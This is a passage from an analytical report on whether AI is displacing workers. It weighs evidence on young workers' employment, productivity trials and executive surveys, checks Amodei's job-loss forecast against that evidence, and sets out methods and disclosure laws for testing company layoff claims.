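Higher interest rates are one possible explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies usually hire less when borrowing costs more. Two of the papers that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after rates began to rise and before ChatGPT's release. Fabien Curto Millet, an economist at Google, co-wrote one of them, so in this case an AI vendor's employee was arguing that AI was not to blame.

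Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their August paper tests this by adjusting for how strongly each occupation usually reacts to rates, and also for remote work and education. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms that had used ADP since 2018.

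| Adjusted for | Ages 22 to 25 | Ages 35 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | +1.5 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction. It may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies and banks. Their better argument is that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

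Over-hiring during the pandemic is a stronger explanation for the early part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 took the gap well below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Excluding computer occupations didn't change the estimate, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

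The evidence also weakens the tax explanation for the gap. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the gap also exists among occupations and firms that do little research, and it has widened since Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

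Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Managers may prefer experienced staff when nobody is in the office to train a beginner, and most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. Using online professional profiles, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly reduces the link between AI and junior hiring. The Stanford group followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data and found that the link remained, so the result seems to depend on the dataset. Fairlie and Wu found no general rise in graduate unemployment, but they did find some sign of a relationship with remote work.

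Education is the only adjustment that halves the Stanford estimate, from 18 points to 9. Which figure is better depends on why occupations with many graduates have done worse. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so AI itself may be the cause. In that case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect, and 18 points is better. If graduates have instead suffered from something else, such as two years of disrupted university teaching, 9 points is better. The estimate with all the adjustments is too imprecise to rule out zero. One piece of evidence favours AI as the cause, because disrupted university teaching can't explain it: among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI have declined while the least exposed have grown.

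The most serious doubt is whether the payroll data represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 points behind those in the least exposed in the Stanford sample of ADP payroll records. The American Community Survey, a much larger government household survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points over the same period, with a margin of error that includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its answers. ADP's clients are also larger than the average employer, and job titles are missing for about 30% of the workers, so the researchers fill them in from the same workers' other records where they can. If the true national gap in 2024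 was closer to 2 points than to 13, the decline is real for ADP's clients but much less important for the country.

Other government records support the direction of the finding, if not its size. Census economist Lee Tucker, who also worked on the study of college majors, found that exposed industries hired fewer young workers and that interest rates played only a limited role. The Dallas Fed found that among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

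Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom most likely explain most of the slowdown in 2022 and 2023, with AI explaining a growing part of it since. SIEPR takes a similar view on timing. After the Stanford group added its controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then, more companies were using AI and the models could do more.

### Comparing the figures with Amodei's forecast

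Amodei's figure of half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost is consistent with only the lower end of his 10% to 20% range for unemployment. About 100 million Americans work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. If a quarter of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would put 12.5 million people out of work, or a little over 7% of the labour force. Added to today's 4.2% unemployment, that gives a rate between 11% and 12% if none of them finds other work. Reaching 20% would require losses far beyond entry-level jobs.

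The measured effects are much smaller than forecast. According to Fort Worth Inc., the fall in young people's employment estimated by the Dallas Fed would have raised overall unemployment by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if everyone affected had become unemployed. The one-year version of the forecast, which ended in May 2026, was therefore wrong. The five-year version runs until May 2030, and whether it is on track depends on how one expects the effects to develop over that time.

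The table shows two paths from May 2025 to the forecast's milder outcome of 10% unemployment. In the first, AI eliminates the same number of jobs each year. In the second, the number doubles each year, which is closer to Amodei's description of AI progress as exponential.

| By May of | Entry-level jobs lost, steady path | Unemployment, steady path | Entry-level jobs lost, doubling path | Unemployment, doubling path |
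|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 5.4% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 6.5% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 2028 | 30% | 7.7% | 11% | 5.5% |
| 2029 | 40% | 8.8% | 24% | 7.0% |
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

On the steady path, unemployment should have been about 5.7% in September 2026. It was 4.2%, so that path is already far too high. The doubling path put it at about 4.5%. That gap of about 0.3 points is only slightly larger than the survey's usual sampling error, and a small improvement elsewhere in the economy could hide it.

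Young workers' employment fits the forecast somewhat better than unemployment does. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the Stanford gap widened from 15% to 19%, so young people in exposed jobs lost about 5% relative to their less exposed peers in eleven months. The steady path would require a loss of about 9% over that time, and the doubling path less than 2%. Even if AI caused only half of the widening, the doubling path would still be possible. But comparison with the government survey suggests that the ADP figures may exaggerate the national decline, and the exposed occupations include some jobs that few people would call white-collar.

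The gap took about 32 months to reach 15% and another 11 months to grow by roughly 4 points, so it has been widening at a fairly constant rate, perhaps a little more slowly than before. For a forecast based on exponential progress to be right, the widening has to speed up. On the doubling path, about 3% of entry-level jobs would be lost in the year to May 2027, which is less than the present pace, then 6% and 13% in the next two years. If the gap is still growing by 4 or 5 points a year in the middle of 2028, Amodei's forecast will be very hard to defend. If he meant the window to start again with his January 2026 essay, the date for that test is early 2029.

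A forecast of this size could come true without mass layoffs. In the earlier example, where 30% of junior staff leave or win promotion each year, a company that cut its junior hiring by 60% and kept it at that level would have half as many juniors after five years without dismissing anyone.

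## What productivity data show

Employment data can show that a company has fewer staff, but not whether those who remain get all the work done. An employer can replace staff with AI and maintain its output only if output per worker (labour productivity) rises enough to make up for the missing staff. A 10% cut in staff requires a gain of 11%. When Block cut about 40% of its jobs, each remaining employee had to produce about two-thirds more for the company to maintain its output. Researchers have looked for such gains in single tasks, whole projects, companies and national economies, and have mostly found smaller gains at each larger scale.

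### Timing programmers with and without AI

The best-known controlled trial found that AI made people slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran it with tools from February to June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the design. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from established software projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed them up, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

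METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

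A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

METR tried a different design in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had AI and eight hours of active work to make the same program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the trial can't show how many programmers AI could replace.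 But the difference between the two Claude models was larger than the whole effect of AI in the second trial.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found productivity gains outside programming, in writing, legal analysis, consulting and customer support.

### Completing a whole project

A worker who writes reports 20% faster still has to find out what the client wants, chase missing figures and fix what the client dislikes. A better test of replacement is whether AI can finish a project on its own. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November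 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

That increase can make trying AI first cheaper than going straight to a freelancer. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $50. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a 2.5% success rate, trying AI first costs about $558 on average, more than the freelancer alone. At 41.3% it costs about $364, a saving of 27%, and freelancers get 59% of the projects they used to get. In this example, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than 14% of the time, a rate the best models passed during 2026.

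The index supports the claim that AI can now do a large share of self-contained remote projects without help. It doesn't show that AI could do 41% of jobs. Freelance projects suit AI unusually well, because the client has written down what they want and supplied the files. An employee often has to work out what is wanted, and also remembers what went wrong last year. The calculation also assumes the client can spot bad work at a cost of $50, which is harder with a tax return than with a logo. On the other hand, the index counts a result that falls slightly short as a failure, even if a person could fix it in half an hour.

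Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That is only one organisation's standard, but the comparison is closer to the one an employer makes before cutting a post.

AI changed demand for freelance work before AI agents could complete many freelance projects. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

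### What executives report about their companies

*Firm Data on AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published in February 2026 and revised in March, found that about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their companies. The abstract first put the share that saw no effect on jobs or productivity at "over 80%", and the revision raised it to nine in ten. The researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three of the four panels, which helps them recruit real executives.

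In August 2026, the technology site Futurism presented a similar result as new evidence in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026). The article links to the same NBER paper, so the two reports are evidence from one study. The executives had given their answers at least seven months before the article appeared.

They chose among five answers about AI's effect on employment over the past three years: an increase of more than 5%, a smaller increase, no change, a smaller decrease, or a decrease of more than 5%. The researchers counted the large effects as 7.5% and the small ones as 2.5%, then took averages. They asked the same question about productivity, defined as sales per employee, and about the next three years.

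| Country | Firms using AI | Effect on employment, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years | Expected effect on employment, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Britain | 71% | −0.14% | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | +0.9% | Smaller than in the US |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | +0.9% | Smaller than in the US |
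| All four | 69% | About zero | +1.4% | −0.7% |

89% of firms reported no effect on productivity so far, and the average gain was 0.29%. If the other 11% account for all of it, they gained about 2.6% on average. But the method understates very large gains, because it would count a firm whose sales per employee had doubled as having gained only 7.5%. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for a separate NBER paper and found substantial variation between firms.

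These are executives' estimates of what would have happened without AI, and METR's programmers misjudged that even for their own work. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them didn't use it at all, so they may have missed changes lower down in their companies. In the survey's favour, the American and British panels have tracked national output and employment closely for a decade. Executives' one-year forecasts of their own sales and staffing have also been accurate, though forecasting a fast-changing technology over three years is harder.

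If output per worker rises by 1.4%, a firm can produce the same amount with about 1.4% fewer staff. The executives instead expected to cut employment by about 0.7% and produce 0.8% more. The researchers estimated that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British firms that expected a reduction said about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people, which is consistent with the American evidence on young workers.

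Even the American figure of 1.2% over three years is far below Amodei's forecast, in which losing half of entry-level office jobs would put about 7% of the labour force out of work. But in early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and less than a year later they expected 1.4%. American employees who answered the same questions thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

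### Savings that fall short of the target

Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed 951 companies around the world about their spending on automation and AI. The table covers the companies that measured their savings.

| Cost saving | Companies that aimed for it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | 40% |
| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |

Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* summarises the figures as "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive." This is a gloomy summary from a firm that sells advice on how to do better. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% of companies saved more than 10% and 14% saved more than 21%.

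Savings of this size can be consistent with the tiny effects in the NBER survey, because a 15% saving probably refers only to the work that a company automated. If that work accounts for a tenth of its costs, the company saves 1.5% overall. Bain's survey also measured costs rather than staff or output, and a company can cut its costs by paying a supplier less.

Bain's example of success is a team at Amazon that tracks changes in value-added tax rules around the world. The staff used to spend 26 minutes on each update and now spend two, and they accept 80% of the AI's summaries without changes. A team that handled 50 updates a week would save 20 hours, or half of one person's time. The task takes 92% less time, but that saving isn't enough to eliminate a full-time job, and the tax staff presumably have other work.

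Most companies also keep people involved. Only 7% run fully autonomous agents, while 38% require a person to approve what the agent does and 32% bring in a person only for exceptions. Among companies that met their savings targets, 50% ran agents autonomously or with a person only for exceptions, compared with 38% of those that missed. Bain reads this as a warning against business cases that assume full automation. The successful companies may also have chosen work that needed less checking.

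Sales per employee, the measure in the NBER survey, doesn't account for what a company spends on AI, so a company could look more productive on that measure and still earn less. That spending can be large. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Altman called companies' concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

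Layoffs may reduce the productivity gains that supposedly led to them. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh whom Tangermann quotes, argues that job cuts attributed to AI turn employees against it, and that employees' attitude toward AI is among the best predictors of whether a firm that uses it becomes more productive.

### The national figures

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has begun to raise American productivity a little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he wrote that "if you squint, you can see signs of it", but he called the signs "debatable and not large".

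The larger effects he finds come from spending. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the gain to about 0.6%. These gains reflect heavy buying by AI companies and don't show that their customers produce more per worker, so executives can't cite them as evidence that AI is replacing staff.

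The boom also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points in Furman's model. That is also the gap between the actual rate in September and the expected rate if Amodei were right and job losses were doubling every year. Spending on AI could therefore be hiding some of the job losses AI causes, but unemployment changes by this much for many reasons.

In July 2026, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that American labour productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that time. Productivity grew by about 14% over those six and a half years, so AI would account for a small fraction of the growth. His preferred forecast is that growth settles at around 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, rather than the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

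With about 160 million Americans at work, a productivity gain of half a percent equals the output of roughly 800,000 people. By Challenger's count, employers had attributed about 197,000 announced job cuts to AI since the start of 2025. A gain too small for economists to agree on would therefore be enough to account for all of those cuts, so weak national productivity figures can't show that they were AI washing.

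The same arithmetic gives less support to the big forecasts. If 12.5 million people lost entry-level office jobs and the economy still produced as much, output per remaining worker would have to rise by about 8%, or 1.6% a year over five years on top of normal growth. The required rise would be somewhat smaller if entry-level staff produce less than average. That isn't far above the one extra percentage point a year that Furman expects, but he expects it as part of fairly normal growth, in which most people who lose one job find another.

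Economists disagree about whether the productivity gain exists yet. Fortune reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the study of young workers, calculated productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025 and saw it as the start of a "harvest phase" for earlier investment. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that, by his own calculations, the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that extra equipment and labour can't explain. He found that this measure had fallen in the data so far for 2026.

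*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also found small effects on productivity. They think the recent pickup mostly comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Their point about timing is a strong objection to Brynjolfsson's reading, since AI can't have caused growth that began before companies used it. AI may still have helped to sustain that growth since.

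### Why faster tasks don't add up

Google DeepMind is especially likely to show any productivity gains from AI, because its staff know the tools well and have strong reasons to use them. In October 2026 AI was writing most of its production code. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's better-than-expected score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

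Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, and the rest goes to deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, each project would take 25% less time, so the team could finish a third more projects a year. If people still spent a third of the old coding time steering and checking the AI, the team would finish only 20% more. The share of code that AI writes, which executives often quote, could be the same in both cases.

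Other evidence points to faster progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR divided the increase between AI and other causes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says coding agents are speeding up its research too, though unevenly.

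DeepMind's chief has since sounded more enthusiastic than Google's report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes a late-November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The two statements may cover different periods, and had different audiences. A safety report that found a large speed-up would probably have obliged Google to consider stronger safeguards, while an interview about new models is closer to marketing. Neither the Google report nor METR's assessment measured headcount, and a developer that makes progress twice as fast may not need fewer researchers.

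Ordinary companies also haven't arranged their work for AI. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, compared the situation with the electrification of factories. Manufacturers had built their factories around one large engine that drove every machine through belts, and they got the full benefit of electric power only when they redesigned the factory. Similarly, if a claim passes through five departments and waits two days in each inbox, the customer will hardly notice that AI has halved the time each department spends on it. In Bain's survey, the most common barrier, named by 41% of companies, was getting access to their own data.

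Reorganising can make a company less productive at first, and economists call an early loss followed by a later gain a *J-curve*. Furman told Yicai that some firms have hired a lot of people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet produced more, so their output per worker has fallen. Most firms haven't really begun to use AI, while perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a great deal. If that 10% gained 15%, another 20% lost 3% and the rest saw no change, the average gain would be 0.9%. An executive at one of the successful firms and a sceptical economist could then both be describing their evidence correctly. The J-curve is plausible, but it also lets optimists treat bad results as a sign of good ones to come, so they should say by what year they expect the gain.

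### How soon these findings go out of date

Findings about single tasks go out of date fastest. METR found that programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025, but within a year it thought they were probably faster with AI. People still cite the slowdown as evidence that AI doesn't help, which was reasonable in the summer of 2025 but isn't now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index has changed even faster, and its 2.5% figure was out of date well before the index was 13 months old.

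The company surveys go out of date more slowly, because firms take time to sign contracts and change procedures, but the NBER answers predate all the 2026 models in METR's November trial. The Fed staff paper mostly reflects evidence up to June 2026. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If the share of executives who see no effect on productivity is still near 89% in the late-2026 answers, slow reorganisation will look like the main obstacle, since the models' abilities have changed so much. A sharp fall in that share would be the first good sign that gains on individual tasks were raising productivity across whole companies.

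National productivity figures will probably be the last to show AI's effects. If AI added one percentage point to annual productivity growth from the start of 2027, economists would need several years of data to distinguish the increase from ordinary fluctuations, and statisticians would revise the first estimates during that time. By then, employers would have made many of the staffing decisions that the figures could have informed.

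## How to test a claim that AI has replaced workers

National productivity figures will come too late to help anyone judge a new layoff announcement, but readers can check much of it themselves. The first step is to work out what the company has claimed. "AI has replaced 400 of our people" contains at least five claims: that the software can do the work, that the company has installed it, that it finishes the work without help, that 400 jobs have been eliminated, and that the software is the reason. A company can prove one of these and leave readers to assume the rest.

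Lee (2026), in *Position*, offers researchers who try to predict AI's effect on work a similar distinction between the tasks AI can do at a given quality and cost and the tasks it does in practice. The gap depends on cost, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and whether the output is good enough for whoever uses it next.

| Claim | Evidence to look for | What companies often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
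| AI can do the work | Tests on the company's own past cases, graded by people who don't know whether a person or the AI answered | A benchmark score or a demonstration |
| The company has deployed it | The system's name, its start date and the share of cases that go to it | The number of staff with a licence |
| AI completes the work unaided | Logs of cases it closed with no person involved, minus those where the customer came back | The number of conversations it held |
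| Posts have gone | Payroll before and after, including contractors and vacancies left open | A target for some later year |
| AI caused the cuts | Case volumes, dates and a comparison with similar teams that had no AI | The chief executive's explanation |

Klarna's figure of 700 agents measured chat volume, so it belongs in the third row. Salesforce's reduction in support staff belongs in the fourth row. The fifth row remains unresolved for Salesforce because the company transferred staff and left posts unfilled.

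A claim that a firm has deployed AI can mean many things. About 20% of American firms use AI according to the Census Bureau's survey, while more than half of Ramp's customers pay for it. SIEPR attributes such differences mainly to who was surveyed and whether large firms are given more weight. Most firms that use AI limit it to one or two functions or use it only occasionally. Counts of how much staff use AI are even weaker evidence, because staff can inflate them. Amazon employees gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

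The third row needs the most care, because vendors choose what counts as a resolved case. Suppose an AI agent closes 10,000 cases a month, and 15% of those customers write again within a week about the same problem. The agent has resolved at most 8,500 cases, and fewer if some customers gave up.

Readers can also check the rows in order. If the company hadn't deployed the system when it cut the jobs, the software wasn't doing those people's work. The layoff was at best anticipatory, and the reader doesn't need to check the remaining rows.

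### Counting the posts

Suppose a company says that AI replaced 400 of its 1,000 customer-support staff, and payroll records confirm that 600 remain. Further investigation shows that an outside contractor took over 80 of the jobs, and that another 100 would have gone anyway because customers had left. Of the people whose jobs AI did replace, 120 moved to other teams.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts the company says AI replaced | 400 |
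| Posts whose work went to a contractor | −80 |
| Posts that would have gone anyway because customers left | −100 |
| **Posts attributable to AI** | **220** |
| People from those posts who moved to other teams | −120 |
| **People who lost their jobs because of AI** | **100** |

The company's figure is almost twice the 220 posts that AI removed and four times the 100 people it put out of work. An investor who wants to know how much work the software does should use 220, and a union should probably use 100. The people in the other 180 posts the company counted may have lost their jobs too, but not to AI.

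Payroll and contracts can supply every number in the table except the 100 posts that would have gone even without AI. That number has to be estimated, usually from the amount of work. If each of the original 1,000 employees handled 2,000 cases a year, together they handled two million. If departing customers took a tenth of those cases with them, 1.8 million would remain, and 900 people could handle those without any AI.

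The same figures help check how much work the AI did. The 600 remaining staff and the equivalent of 80 contractors can handle 1.36 million cases at the old pace, which leaves 440,000. If AI replaced 220 people, its logs should record roughly that many cases closed without human help. If they record 150,000, AI has done the work of about 75 people, and either the remaining workers are handling cases faster or customers are waiting longer.

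Staff may be working faster because AI helps them, which would also let the company cut posts. But if the software closed no cases by itself, each person would have to handle about 2,650 a year, 32% more than before. In a study of a large call centre, summarised by SIEPR, an AI assistant raised human agents' productivity by 15%, with gains of about 30% among novices and none among the most skilled. A 15% gain would let about 783 people handle the 1.8 million cases, a saving of 117 posts. For this kind of help to explain a cut of 220 posts, the company would need unusually good software or unusually inexperienced staff.

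Outsiders rarely see case logs, so they will often have to work with ranges. If between 5% and 15% of cases were lost with departing customers, 50 to 150 posts would have gone anyway, and AI accounts for 170 to 270. From the announcement alone, a reader who knows nothing about contractors or customers can conclude only that AI removed between 0 and 400 of the posts.

### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't

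Where many companies have adopted AI, economists can estimate the counterfactual from other firms instead of from one company's case volumes. The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change at firms that adopted AI and subtracts the change at similar firms that didn't:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁)

*A* is employment at the adopters, *N* is employment at the non-adopters, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after adoption.

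| | Staff before | Staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters (average) | 500 | 450 | −10% |
| Non-adopters (average) | 400 | 380 | −5% |
| Difference | | | −5 percentage points |

Employment fell by 10% at the firms that adopted AI and by 5% at those that did not, so the estimated effect of AI is 5 percentage points, or 25 posts at the average adopter. Looking only at the adopters would attribute the whole 10% to AI. Subtracting posts instead of percentages gives an estimate of 30, because it assumes that, without AI, a firm of 500 would have lost the same 20 posts as a firm of 400. Percentages are usually the better choice when the groups differ in size.

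The method assumes that, without AI, adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters did. This assumption is known as parallel trends. But firms choose whether to adopt, and Lee points out that they do so where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest obstacles. That can make the assumption badly wrong, for example if fast-growing firms are the ones that buy AI.

| | Growth without AI | AI's true effect | Growth observed |
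|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that buy AI | +8% | −5 points | +3% |
| Firms that don't | +2% | 0 | +2% |

The calculation gives +1 point, so a researcher would report that AI slightly raised employment when AI had actually cut it by 5 points. The study of Ramp's customers, which found that AI buyers grew, has this weakness. The error can also go the other way. If firms in trouble buy AI to save money, and would have shrunk by 10% regardless, a researcher making the same comparison would blame AI for a 12-point loss it didn't cause.

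Lee adds that the labour market can drive adoption as well as be changed by it. A clinic that can't find receptionists may buy software to answer the phone. It then has fewer staff than similar clinics, and someone comparing them carelessly would conclude that the software had replaced workers, when the clinic had been unable to hire them.

Researchers can partly test for this by looking at the years before adoption. In the table's example, future adopters would already have been growing 6 points a year faster than the rest. Subtracting that gap from the +1 gives −5, which is correct as long as the gap would have continued. The comparison is much more believable if the two groups grew at similar rates for several years and diverged only after one of them bought AI.

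Checking earlier years doesn't help when adopters affect the firms they are compared with. Suppose AI lets adopters answer customers faster and win business from the other firms, and both groups cut 5% of their staff. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be zero, even though AI caused all the losses.

A company can avoid most of these problems by introducing the software in stages. The employer in the call-centre study did this, so researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. An employer that wanted to prove its claim could, at very little cost, choose at random which offices got the AI first, then publish staffing and response times for both groups. An employer that has already cut staff everywhere at once can no longer make this comparison, which would have been the best evidence for its claim.

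### Warning signs in the announcement

Most readers will have only a press release and a few news reports, but they can still look for details the company could easily have included if the claim were true.

The most telling omission from a company's claim is the name of the AI system. An employer that has handed the work of 400 people to software knows which software it is and what it does. Block's explanation for its layoffs did not name a system. The second omission is the date the system went into use. Software that started three weeks before the layoffs may have replaced someone, but the company could hardly have known by then how well it worked.

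Savings that the company describes only in the future tense are plans, and such plans tend to exceed the results, as McKinsey found when it asked companies about expected cuts and then about actual ones. Most news coverage does not follow up on these promises, but a reader can record the promised figure and its deadline and check them later.

Whether the speaker sells the product matters less than critics suppose. A vendor's claim should barely change the reader's estimate, according to the earlier likelihood calculation. The right response is to ask for the logs, which a vendor can produce more easily than most companies.

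Rehiring takes longer to show up, but it may appear in public job advertisements, either the company's or its contractor's. But rehiring proves only that the company cut too many jobs. Klarna, for example, rehired people but kept its AI assistant.

None of these signs proves that a claim is false, because lawyers and press officers often remove details from true announcements. If a company does supply details, others can check them.

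Two people who track layoffs recommend much the same to employers. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that workplace AI projects fail because they start from what a company can automate rather than from a business problem. She advises employers to define the problem and the result they want, then compare AI with the way they work now. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly count of job cuts, says the narrowest uses bring benefits first. He cites a large company where AI answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits, which gives personnel staff more time to discuss careers. The Human Resources Director article concludes that a plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns or the skills it builds looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

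The advice to managers to take a measurement before introducing AI also gives everyone else a way to test a company's claim. A company that followed it could publish that measurement alongside the layoffs. In Challenger's example, AI freed time for other work, which doesn't by itself show that any job was eliminated.

### What employers have to tell the government

Companies can give almost any reason for layoffs in a press release, so several legislatures have tried to get the reason in writing. Most of the new rules build on the layoff notices that employers already file under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws.

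| Rule | Status | Would reveal | Would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation question on New York's layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | Which employers blame technology, and which technology | Small cuts, unfilled posts, any employer that leaves the box empty |
| California's SB 951 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Numbers, occupations and job functions that AI takes over in a mass layoff | Small cuts, unfilled posts, proof that the software works |
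| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; sponsors were still urging the governor to sign in late August | Yearly totals of jobs lost, jobs created and posts left empty because of AI | Individual companies' answers |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in both houses of Congress | National totals of AI-related layoffs | Whether the employers' explanations are right |

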